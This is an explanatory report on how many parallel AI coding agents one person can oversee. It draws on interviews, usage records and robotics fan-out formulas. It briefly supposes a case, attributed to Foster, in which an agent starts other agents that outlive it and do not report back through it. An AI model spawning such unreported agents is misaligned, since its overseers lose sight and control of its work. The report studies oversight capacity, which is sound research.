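# Supervising many AI agents at once: how much one person can oversee

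## What does it mean to supervise many agents at once?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things like edit files or run commands. One person, the supervisor, can now start several agents, leave them working, and come back to answer their questions and check their results. Most direct evidence about this practice comes from software development, although engineers have studied people overseeing automated machines since the 1960s.

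*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A developer needs to add a feature, fix a bug and write some missing tests, and starts a separate agent on each using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All three run at the same time. The agent working on the bug soon stops to ask for a clarification, which the developer supplies while the other two continue. Then the agent working on the feature finishes, and the developer reviews the result and sends a follow-up asking for a dark colour theme.

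Each of these runs is a session, in which one agent works on one task. Each session has its own history of instructions, actions and replies. A background agent keeps working while its supervisor does something else. According to Anthropic's documentation, a background session in Claude Code continues after the person closes the window but stops if the computer shuts down. A session may halt because the agent lacks information and asks a question, or because it issues a permission prompt, a request to approve a single action before the agent takes it. The supervisor can type the answer to a question from an overview screen but has to open the session to deal with a permission prompt. Coding sessions often end in a pull request, a proposed code change that someone submits for checking before it joins the main code.

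### The supervisor's work in five steps

The developer in this case assigns work, monitors it, answers questions, approves actions and judges results. Adding agents increases nearly all of this work, but at different rates and for different reasons.

Assigning means writing down what the agent should do and where it should stop. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise. One developer described writing down the situation, the success criteria and the cautions every time. That effort rises with the number of tasks, but part of it is fixed because developers also keep files of standing instructions that later sessions can reuse.

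Someone supervising several agents at once has to keep them from interfering with each other's work. The number of pairs that might edit the same file grows from three with three agents to fifteen with six. Of 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed before building their own supervision tool, 11 divided up code and tasks to avoid such overlap. One had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

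A person can read one agent's output as it appears, but nobody can do that for three agents at once. Park and colleagues found that their participants distinguished monitoring an agent from simply waiting for it. While waiting, one participant planned and assigned the next task; another did other work or watched YouTube. This waiting time makes it possible to run a second agent. So as people add agents, each one tends to get less attention, and there are more places where something can go wrong unseen. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed relied on four signals that a session needed them: it had finished, asked something, hit an error, or taken much longer than it should. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but those were the signals the developers most consistently missed.

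The work of answering agents' questions and approving their actions depends on the number of agents multiplied by how often each one stops. Four agents that rarely stop can require less of this work than one that stops every minute. A developer running five or six things at once told Long and colleagues of being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Supervisors can eliminate most approvals, though not answers, by granting wider permission in advance. The number of agents then hardly affects the approval work, but any risk the prompts were there to catch remains.

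The supervisor has to check every finished task, so the amount of checking grows with the agents' output. If a result is bad, the supervisor either sends the agent back with corrections or repairs the work by hand, and then has to check it again. A participant in the study by Park and colleagues explained that planning does not remove the need for checking, because the agent fills gaps in the plan by guessing, and the guesses become visible only in the result.

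Developers talk more about judging agents' work than about watching agents. In a first batch of 30 Reddit threads, Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned reviewing finished work and 73 concerned monitoring. The threads came from a ranking by how much they discussed supervision, and people may write most about what annoys them, so the counts are a poor guide to how much time developers spend on each. They are consistent, though, with the fact that a supervisor can skip watching an agent but still has its result to judge.

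### Supervisory control

The older name for this kind of work is supervisory control, which means directing machines that otherwise run themselves. It began as a way to control machines from far away. An operator on Earth who steers a machine on the moon by hand must wait for each signal to travel there and back before making the next move. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recounts how engineers got around this delay by sending the machine goals and letting it handle the fine movements. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined the same arrangement for vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea.

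In 1983, the US National Research Council convened a workshop that produced definitions of supervisory control that still apply. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it broadly as everything a person does when dealing through a computer with a complex, partly automatic process. In the strict definition, the person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing the effects of its own actions and acting on them with no more than blanket authorisation. Supervising a coding agent that runs the tests, reads the failure and edits the code again meets the strict definition.

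The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with human staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summaries. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager has to be involved. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that in a complex system whose parts act semi-independently, the supervisor "cannot simultaneously be aware of all events". So they wanted the system to show only what a decision requires and to alert the supervisor when something may need attention. They also expected one supervisor to serve many machines, which is the origin of later research on fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can keep usefully at work.

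A supervisor goes through a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Coding agents change this cycle in two ways. Park and colleagues observed that planning and instructing largely merge, because the agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. Judging the finished work, which the older cycle treats as part of monitoring, also becomes a separate stage.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from conventional processes: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Conventional automation follows a policy that its designers fixed beforehand and could inspect and test before anyone used it. An agent works out its course of action while it runs, from a goal that the supervisor has usually specified only in part. An instrument can show whether an autopilot is holding its altitude, but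 a request for a new feature has many possible results, several of which will pass the tests without being what the developer meant.

### Situation awareness

Supervisors can intervene well only if they know what is going on. Researchers call this situation awareness and usually use Mica Endsley's definition, which opens the chapter on the subject in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Her definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

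Suppose the agent fixing the bug has stopped. At the first level, the developer notices this. At the second, the developer understands that the agent has found two possible repairs and needs the developer to choose one. At the third, the developer sees that the agent writing tests is about to base them on behaviour that one of those repairs would change. A developer can reach the first level for every session on the screen without reaching the third for any of them.

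*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on acquiring and interpreting information. Supervising parallel sessions requires both. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one window, they could not remember, or even find, the instructions they had given in another. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, which announces an overview screen for sessions, describes the previous arrangement as many terminal tabs and "an overloaded mental ledger".

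Such a screen helps most with the first level. Claude Code's version groups sessions under headings such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Ready for review", and gives each session a one-line summary. According to Anthropic, a small AI model writes these summaries, and updates between summaries come from the session's own recent output. The supervisor is therefore reading a report of the work, which can contain the same errors as the work.

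### Three numbers that people confuse

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on which agents are counted. There are at least three options: the agents running, the agents whose state the supervisor knows, and the agents whose work the supervisor checks. A developer might have eight agents running, be able to say what five are doing and why, and read the output of two. Any of these numbers would be a fair answer.

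Tools can improve the first two without improving the third. Long and colleagues roughly tested this with 16 developers, who did matched coding tasks with and without a tool that planned parallel work, logged each session and flagged the ones needing attention. With the tool, they completed tickets (small units of assigned work) at a 63% higher rate, ran an average of one more agent at peak, and found it easier to keep track. Neither their sense of control nor their sense of having redirected an agent successfully improved significantly. The tasks were short and the group was small, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and feeling in control is different from checking the work. Still, one would expect these results if knowing where the agents are and being able to judge their work are separate abilities. One developer in the earlier interviews illustrated the difference, saying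 "I'm not looking at code" when describing a habit of catching up from the agents' written notes.

Some people limit how many agents they run to how much work they can review. *New trend*, an early account in a newsletter for software engineers, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who could review and complete only one significant change at a time but kept finding smaller tasks to start alongside it. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, had cut back on parallel agents because his mind could review only so much.

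Helper agents further complicate the count. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* distinguishes tasks that a person hands out and checks on later from work in which Claude coordinates a group of workers. A session reports its result to the person who started it, while a subagent reports to the session that started it. One Claude Code command has the agent split a large change among 5 to 30 subagents. The overview screen does not list subagents as separate rows, so a developer looking at three sessions may have dozens of agents at work.

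When asking how many agents a person can direct, it makes sense to count the three sessions, because the developer wrote three assignments and will get three results back. The helpers still matter when the developer reviews the results, because the results include their edits, and a change that twenty helpers produced can take far longer to read than one agent's bug fix. Foster points to a harder case, in which an agent starts others that outlive it and pursue their own goals. Counting only the parent is no longer justified there, because the other agents don't report back through it.

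The main question is whether the second and third numbers limit the work as the first one rises, or fall behind without anyone noticing. In the first case, agents sit idle waiting for answers, finished pull requests pile up, and the supervisor starts fewer sessions. The wasted machine time is obvious to everyone. In the second, the supervisor approves faster, reads less and keeps adding agents, and the count of completed tasks looks excellent until a fault turns up that a reader would have caught. The same developer can do both in an afternoon, holding up a change to the payment code for an hour while approving the new tests without reading them.

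## How many agents do people run, and how do they keep track of them?

Developers who regularly run agents in parallel usually have about three sessions going at once, according to interviews Long and colleagues held with 14 developers at Microsoft in June 2026. Eight of them said they usually run three, and most worked with two to four. The most sessions each had run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described sending small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

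Participants in Long and colleagues' study estimated that, on average, they spent 45% of their coding time with several AI sessions running, 49% with one, and 6% without AI. The study had asked for volunteers with extensive experience of parallel sessions, and half of those who volunteered were doctoral students on research internships, so the estimates describe keen early users rather than developers in general.

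The interviewees tended to start another session while they waited for an agent to finish or for tests to run. One described trying to keep "them and myself busy". For someone who adds sessions to fill waiting time, the obvious point to stop is when there is no waiting left. With agents that ask a lot of questions, that may happen at two or three sessions.

### Most people run one or two

Usage records give lower numbers than the interviews. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, examined a week of activity in June 2026 on Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. About 64% of people with personal accounts and 67% of those with business accounts never had two agents working at the same time. Most of the rest never ran more than two at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, who know the tools well and can use them without limit, only 11% kept to one agent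 at a time, and 29% ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

Claude Code use is similar. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of records, in which 84% of users peaked at one or two sessions at once, 11% at three and 5% at four or more. Only 6% of all active time involved more than one agent. Even the users who reached four or more sessions had a single agent active around 80% of the time.

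That 6% is far below the 45% that the interviewees estimated. Some of the gap must come from choosing experienced people to interview, but the two figures also measure different things. The records count agents only while they are working. Johnston and colleagues, for example, counted two agents as concurrent if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Sessions that have stopped to ask a question, or have finished and are waiting to be checked, are not counted even though they still need their supervisor. Peaks can overstate how many agents a person usually runs at once, because a user whose five agents overlap for only one minute has a peak of five for the week.

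Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* asked respondents how many agents their whole team was running, so its figures don't show how many one person runs. The median answer was five and the mean was 10.7, pulled up by a few very large answers such as 256.

Of these figures, OpenAI's staff figures come closest to covering work beyond software, because they include people in legal work, recruiting and sales as well as engineers. The published breakdown is by type of account, so it doesn't show whether recruiters run as many agents as engineers. For research work, Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial of three concurrent research agents, in which users struggled to manage the amount of information. The designers chose the number three, so the trial gives little evidence of how many agents researchers would choose to run. It would be rash to apply any of these numbers to customer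 service or security operations, where a task may last only minutes and a mistake may do harm before anyone reviews it.

### From two agents to tens of thousands

Individual developers have published much higher numbers. These are easier to compare when the reader knows what each developer counts as an agent and how much of the output they still read.

Simon Willison at first doubted that running agents in parallel was worthwhile, because he found it hard enough to review the output of one, but by October 2025 he had changed his mind. *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (Willison, 2025) describes three kinds of task that need little enough review to run alongside his main change. Research tasks give him an answer or a prototype, and he doesn't plan to keep the code. Small maintenance jobs, such as removing a warning message, carry little risk. Code written to his own detailed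 specification is quicker to check because he has already decided how it should work. A month later, he had six terminals open, which he called probably his most extreme case yet. All six were applying the same instructions to different projects, which is a good deal easier to keep track of than six different jobs.

Rémy Duthu, an engineer at the software company Mergify, went from running two agent sessions at once to running a dozen in eleven weeks, not counting the subagents those sessions start. In March 2026 he limited himself to two because each agent needed so many clarifications, approvals and corrections that he couldn't manage a third. By June he was opening a session for nearly every task (Duthu, 2026, *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*). Most of his sessions now go from a stated goal to a finished change without him, and because independent tasks rarely finish at the same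 moment, more than two almost never need him at once. He still finds two simultaneous interruptions as disruptive as before. The number of simultaneous demands he can handle seems to have stayed about the same, while each agent makes far fewer of them.

Every pull request at Mergify still gets a human review, but the company is moving towards a lighter check for simple changes. The reviewer would read the original request and the test, confirm that the change does what was asked, and trust the rest. Duthu writes that he doesn't yet know whether this will work.

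The largest figures come from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development at Anthropic. In January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow and developers are...*, he ran five sessions in numbered terminal tabs and another five to ten in a browser, with notifications when one needed input. In June he told a conference audience that he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days the number reached tens of thousands. He said that another Claude, rather than the user, now prompts most of these agents. The January figure counts sessions Cherny started himself, while the June figure includes all the helpers below them, so comparing the two reveals little about how much more one person can direct. Cherny also has an interest in promoting Claude Code. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of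 Claude Code, says there are days he...*, reports him saying that Claude Code does its own security review, but does not report how much of the code he reads.

At Amazon Web Services, an engineer on the team behind Kiro, the company's agent product, may have as many as 50 agents running. Kathy Kam, who leads the team's engineering, gave this figure in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026). The count includes agents that plan, write, review and fix code, as well as those that open pull requests, so several may be working on the same change. Kam's team looks most closely at decisions that would be hard to undo, such as how the product handles memory. Optional add-ons go through faster because they are easy to change later.

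### Why the counts differ

Leaving out helper agents removes the most spectacular numbers, but it still leaves some developers with three sessions and Duthu with a dozen.

One reason is the size of the tasks. The interviewee who used 20 sessions gave them small issues, and many of the thirty or so tasks that Duthu completed in three weeks were chores that had never been important enough to do. A small task with a clear goal raises few questions and takes little time to check. But large tasks don't always mean fewer agents, because an agent that can work for an hour without help leaves its supervisor that hour for the others. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) repeats a warning that three sessions asking frequent questions can feel like three colleagues interrupting at once.

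The tasks also have to be independent. Kam warned that without planning, an agent produces something "locally optimal" that doesn't suit everyone else. Willison's six projects shared no files, so his agents couldn't interfere with one another. Six agents on a single project would have needed a plan, and perhaps fixes afterwards.

People can also run more agents as models improve, so a count means little without a date. Duthu is the clearest example because his job stayed the same. But he credits both the agents' greater autonomy and the overview screen in Claude Code, and by June he also had more practice. We can't tell from his account how much each contributed.

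How many agents a person can run depends partly on the supervisor. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which an AI model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A typical prompt led to about five agent actions when it came from a novice and about twelve when it came from an expert. An expert can therefore get more done between prompts, which should leave more time for other sessions, though Anthropic did not measure how many sessions each person ran. When parallel agents were new, Gergely Orosz had heard of success with them only among senior engineers. He suggested that these engineers were used to working this way because they often review colleagues' work across two to five projects amid constant interruptions.

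The biggest difference may be whether anyone reads the results. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at a Brazilian bank who worked with four agents in 2025, each with its own role. The engineer reviewed every piece of code that dealt with business rules or that customers would see. An agent wrote the infrastructure code on its own, subject to automatic tests and a final human check of the working product. The engineer was supervising some work closely and some loosely in the same week, and only the close supervision took time for each piece of code.

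Some teams have stopped reading the code their agents write, so review no longer limits how many agents they can run. In February 2026, Willison described one such team at the company StrongDM. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents for close to a week to build a web browser, and they wrote over a million lines of code. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. Even at 40 lines a minute, one person would need more than 400 hours to read all the browser's code.

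Anthropic's advice to its customers is much more modest than Cherny's numbers might suggest. Its guide *Parallel sessions and subagents* recommends starting with two or three sessions and adding more only while review keeps up.

### Five ways of keeping track

Long and colleagues sorted their interviewees' habits into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

Before starting the agents, the developers broke a large goal into smaller tasks. They commonly picked one task to follow closely and left the others to be checked later. They told each agent which files mattered, what to avoid and what would count as success. Nine of the 14 had made such instructions reusable, and one had a standard prompt that made the agent challenge the plan.

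To keep agents from interfering with each other, people commonly give each one a worktree, which is a separate working copy of the same project. Two more cautious developers ran agents in parallel only on separate projects, while another let the agents' work overlap and sorted out the conflicts afterwards. By default, Claude Code gives a background session its own worktree before the session edits any files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it does not do this for an agent team, a group of sessions that share tasks and message each other, so someone has to divide the files among them. Worktrees can't prevent two agents from making changes that work separately but fail when combined.

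Logging means writing down what each agent was asked to do, what it tried and what it decided. Seven developers kept these notes in text files, which they read when they returned to a task and could also give to the next session. The need for such notes grows with the number of sessions. Duthu realised that finding a particular agent days later is a separate problem from knowing which agent needs him now. When reviewers sent comments on a feature, he had to search forty terminal tabs for the session that had built it. He now gives his sessions clear names and keeps each one pinned to the overview until its work is in use. Willison lost a whole feature in February 2026 because he couldn't remember where he had been working on it. He recovered it from Claude Code's automatic logs.

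Observing means trying to see what all the agents are doing without reading everything they write. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to check any session at a glance. Five of these ten split one screen among two to four sessions, which made the windows so small that details were easy to miss. The other four of the 14 gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both groups often missed updates when they looked away, even briefly.

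Triaging means deciding which session to deal with first. Developers watched for a spinner to stop or a blinking dot to go still, and sometimes found an agent still waiting for an answer. People probably miss these urgent questions partly because the spinner stops the same way whether the agent has finished its task or asked a question. Before their experiment, Long and colleagues surveyed 16 developers outside this group of 14, most of them newer to parallel work, and 11 said they missed changes in an agent's status.

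Delays are harder to spot because the developer has to know how long the work should take. One developer became suspicious when a deployment that normally took two or three minutes had run for more than ten. An agent that works steadily on the wrong approach may show no sign of trouble until it finishes. One interviewee, an engineering manager, handled this the same way as with junior staff, by checking whether the agent's approach was sensible as well as whether it was making progress.

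## How can one calculate how many agents a person can handle?

Before coding agents existed, robotics researchers had a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep usefully at work. It uses two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a supervisor can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor must then spend on the robot before leaving it again.

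### The basic formula

Suppose a coding agent works well for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of its supervisor's attention. During those 20 minutes the supervisor can spend 5 minutes on each of four other agents, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. One person can therefore handle five:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 20 / 5 + 1 = 5

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derived the formula by counting how many interactions fit into one period of neglect. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) had reached the same result from the share of the supervisor's time that each robot takes. An agent that needs 5 minutes out of every 25 takes a fifth of that time, so five such agents take all of it.

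Each of the five agents goes through 2.4 rounds of work and attention an hour, which makes 12 rounds in total. Twelve 5-minute interactions fill the hour, so a sixth agent can't raise that total and only makes every agent wait longer. Fan-out is the number of agents beyond which adding more doesn't help. Few people could supervise that many all day, because it leaves them no free time.

The result also depends on the lowest performance the supervisor will accept. Crandall and colleagues plotted how a robot's performance falls as the supervisor neglects it. If the minimum standard is higher, performance falls to it sooner, so neglect time is shorter and fan-out is lower. Two developers with identical agents can therefore have different fan-outs because one has a higher standard.

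A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time. They also imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then works alone for a long time, but whose orders take so long to write that the supervisor gains nothing. Similarly, if a coding agent can run for an hour on a very detailed specification that takes half an hour to write, the fan-out is 60 / 30 + 1 = 3, lower than for the agent that needed help every 20 minutes.

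Real agents rarely all have the same task. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Imagine three sessions:

| Session | Neglect time | Interaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Building a feature | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Writing tests | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

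One agent that needs help often can make a team unworkable even when the supervisor has time left over. Together, these agents need about 71% of the supervisor's time, but the bug-fixing agent can go only 4 minutes without help, and the feature takes 8 minutes of attention at a stretch. The bug-fixing agent will sometimes have to wait unless the supervisor interrupts work on the feature halfway.

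### Why people leave robots alone for less time than they could

Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure. For *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These neglect times were much longer than those they saw when people used the robots. Videos of the sessions showed two reasons. People redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end. They also didn't trust the robots to get around small obstacles, so they set nearby goals that they were sure a robot could reach. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of a robot's running time its user spent watching it.

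They switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot either stops making progress or gets another command. Their version of the formula divides activity time by interaction time, without adding one. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working during the interaction, because activity time then includes the interaction. If the robot stands still during the interaction, the newer version gives one fewer. In the example above, it gives four, the number of agents working at any moment while the supervisor deals with the fifth.

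In the experiments, people searched a simulated maze with robots, steering each one by dragging a marker to where it should go. A simple robot stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot could get around small obstacles but got trapped in dead ends, and a "plan" robot worked out a path through the area within range of its sensors. The first volunteers were paid but often didn't try very hard, so Olsen and Wood organised races with cash prizes, eight people at a time. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and took the average number moving as the fan-out.

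| Robot type | Robots moving, dense maze | Robots moving, sparser maze | Computed interaction effort, dense maze | Computed interaction effort, sparser maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

In the dense maze, people kept three and a half times as many plan robots moving as simple ones, and in the sparser maze nearly five times as many. They also kept nearly twice as many plan robots moving in the sparser maze as in the dense one. So fan-out depends on the task as well as on the person and the robot.

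The last two columns show a test of the formula. Nobody can see how long a person spends thinking about a robot, so Olsen and Wood divided activity time by fan-out to get what they called interaction effort. All three robots had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the effort should have been the same for each. In these two races it did not differ significantly, which supports the formula, but only indirectly.

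In later races, Olsen and Wood slowed the bounce robots down, which let each one go longer without help. The average number moving rose from 1.62 to 4.44, but the effort per interaction also rose by about 39%. They attributed this increase to monitoring more robots and recalling what each one was doing, an effect that psychologists have measured separately in research on interrupted tasks. The basic formula treats interaction time as fixed, so it tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle when teams are large.

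Fan-out can also fall simply because the agents have become faster. A coding agent that works twice as fast but stops at the same points has a neglect time of 10 minutes instead of 20, which lowers the fan-out from five to three. But the three fast agents get through 12 rounds an hour, the same as the five slow ones.

Olsen and Wood expected total output to rise with the number of robots and then level off at a "fan-out plateau". They drew this curve as a hypothesis but did not measure it, because that would have required many trials at every team size. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) later credited them with finding a plateau at about eight robots, but the original races don't support that number. Olsen and Wood measured the average number of robots moving, which ranged from 0.89 to 9.09 depending on the robot and the maze.

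### Adding the time agents spend waiting

In the basic formula the supervisor turns to each robot at the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption for uncrewed aircraft. They argued that people can work on only one complex problem at a time, so an aircraft may have to queue while the operator deals with another. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They added both delays, as wait time (WT), to the bottom of the fraction:

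fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Suppose the agents in the first example spend an average of 3 minutes queueing, and the supervisor needs another 2 minutes to remember what each one was doing. The fan-out falls from five to three:

20 / (5 + 3 + 2) + 1 = 3

Cummings and Mitchell count those 2 minutes of reorientation as part of interaction time, but the result is the same. If each agent's question also goes unnoticed for 10 minutes, the fan-out is only two.

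Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, took part in a test of the idea. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to hit a series of air-defence targets on schedule. After up to two hours of training, everyone did one 30-minute session with 7 events that required a change of plan and another with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the scheduling display. The most basic was a table of text, the second showed the schedule as a timeline, and the third added the computer's warnings and recommendations. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

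Queue waits averaged 35 seconds, and unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all delay in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, even counting the time operators spent dealing with the drones as delay. Adding wait time to the formula lowered the estimated fan-out for the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

The 36% drop came with the most automated display, on which operators only had to step in for exceptions. The computer handled the routine commands, but a person still had to notice when a drone was in the wrong place or its plan no longer made sense. The display with recommendations led operators to become absorbed in fixing the busy periods that the computer predicted and miss drones that needed attention.

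Cummings and Mitchell warn that the percentages are rough because only three people used each display. Everyone also had four drones throughout, so only the calculated limit fell, and the experiment didn't show that people performed better with fewer drones. Its more useful finding for agent supervision is how much of the delay came from people not noticing that a drone needed attention. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed also had trouble noticing agents' questions.

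### How well the formulas predict

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) varied the number of robots. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to carry objects out of a maze. After eight minutes, the maze "blew up", destroying anything still inside. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for work that a robot can't do alone.

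This time, the number of objects collected rose as teams grew to six robots and then levelled off. People with six or eight robots also left more robots behind in the maze than people with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot matters compared with a collected object.

None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried gave this answer consistently. The basic formula predicted a higher fan-out when the measurements came from sessions with more robots. Its prediction was reasonable using measurements from sessions with six or eight robots, but too low using those with fewer. With more robots, interaction time hardly changed, but neglect time grew a great deal. People with two robots had time to keep changing their routes, while people with eight let them finish. People with more robots also sent them deeper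 into the maze, so each trip took longer.

Neglect time therefore depends partly on the supervisor's habits. A developer who times two sessions may conclude that agents need attention every few minutes, when the developer is actually interrupting them that often because there is time to do so. The developer more or less has to try running eight sessions to find out whether eight are manageable.

The version with wait time gave steadier predictions, but they were too low, even though Cummings and Mitchell had presented it as an upper limit. This may be partly because waiting time depends on the number of agents. In the worked example, the 3 minutes of queueing arise when five agents compete for one person. With three agents the queue would be shorter, and the formula would then allow more than three. The formula also treats an agent's time in the queue as if it used up the supervisor's attention,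 although the supervisor is spending that time usefully on another agent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the queue directly, with each answer delaying the other tasks waiting for the same person.

### When agents depend on each other

All of these formulas assume that the robots are independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Agents working on separate projects nearly meet this definition, but agents changing the same program often depend on each other, because one may need a function that another is still writing, or both may edit the same file.

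Researchers later extended the model with a measure called coordination demand, the share of a robot's neglect time that the operator must spend on other robots to keep them in step with it. It ranges from zero, when the robots are independent, to one, when coordinating them leaves the operator no free time.

In one experiment, 14 people had to push a box along a corridor with two simulated robots. When they steered by hand, one robot at a time, none of them could do any of a simple matching task on the side, because the box stopped whenever they stopped steering. Coordination demand, the share of a person's time spent coordinating the robots, was therefore one, which left no time for a separate third robot. It fell when people could give both robots a destination and let them move together, and it was higher when the two robots were different models that pushed unequally.

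Coding agents seldom need such tight control, but coordinating their work affects the calculation in a similar way. Suppose the supervisor spends 5 of every 20 minutes working out how the agents' changes fit together. That leaves 15 minutes for the other agents, enough for three instead of four, so the fan-out drops from five to four. More agents on the same program would probably need more coordination, so the limit could fall further as the team grows.

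Management theorists had worried about the same thing much earlier. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain why a manager's span of control, the number of people who report directly to the manager, should be small. For *n* subordinates, he counted *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1) possible relationships. With five subordinates, the manager has 5 relationships with individuals and 75 with groups, since Graicunas counted each group once for every member who might lead it. The subordinates have another 20 with one another, counting each pair in both directions. The total is 100, and a sixth subordinate raises it to 222.

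Graicunas's formula shows how quickly possible interactions multiply, but it is a poor guide to how many people a manager can handle, because most of those interactions never need the manager's attention. During the 1980s, many companies moved from around four subordinates per manager towards ten, helped by cheap computers that took over some of the reporting. The managers coped, although the formula gives 5,210 relationships for ten subordinates. It overstates the load even more for separate coding sessions, since sessions that don't share files or messages have no relationships with one another. It fits better when agents work as a team and message each other.

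The problem doesn't arise when a single command goes to all the robots. Becker and colleagues ran an online game in which players used the arrow keys to move up to 500 simple robots at once and push an object through a maze. Adding a robot required no extra commands, and the best number for the task seemed to be around 130. Willison saved effort in the same way by giving the same instruction to six coding agents on six projects. The six results can still go wrong in different ways, so this doesn't save effort in checking them.

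Large teams can also be very tiring to supervise. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies from a US military research programme on robot swarms, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor managed it, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

### Measuring neglect time for an AI agent

In *the human is the new bottleneck*, Danjou applies the ratio directly to coding agents. He accepts that a stalled agent just waits, while a neglected drone may crash, but argues that a ratio works the same way whatever the agent is doing. The arithmetic does carry over, but it is harder to know what number to use for neglect time.

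In Olsen and Wood's maze, a robot was making progress if it was moving, and it stopped when it got stuck. But movement doesn't always mean progress, even for robots. Olsen and Goodrich described one that moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end, so it looks effective while its position is getting worse. A coding agent in this state is much harder to spot. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives one reason, which applies to AI systems in general: supervisors have to recognise when a system can't handle a situation, and this is harder when it can produce a wide range of outputs.

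One can easily measure how long an agent runs before it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, a measure similar to Olsen and Wood's activity time. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one run in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, a cutoff nearly double that of three months before.

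These numbers give very different answers. If an agent stops after 45 seconds and then needs a minute of attention, one person can't quite handle two agents. If it runs for 45 minutes and then needs 5, one person can handle ten. Both kinds of run happen in Claude Code, so its fan-out depends on the kind of task, and perhaps on the user too. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, much as the maze users had redirected robots before they got stuck.

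It would help if agents could forecast how long they would run. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents for such forecasts on 222 tasks in coding, research and other computer work, then timed them on the same tasks. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. If a forecast of 20 minutes is wrong by a factor of 2.6, the task actually takes about 8 minutes or 52. With 5 minutes of interaction, the fan-out could be anything from two to eleven. Most forecasts were too long, so a supervisor who trusted them would often come back to an agent that had been idle for some time.

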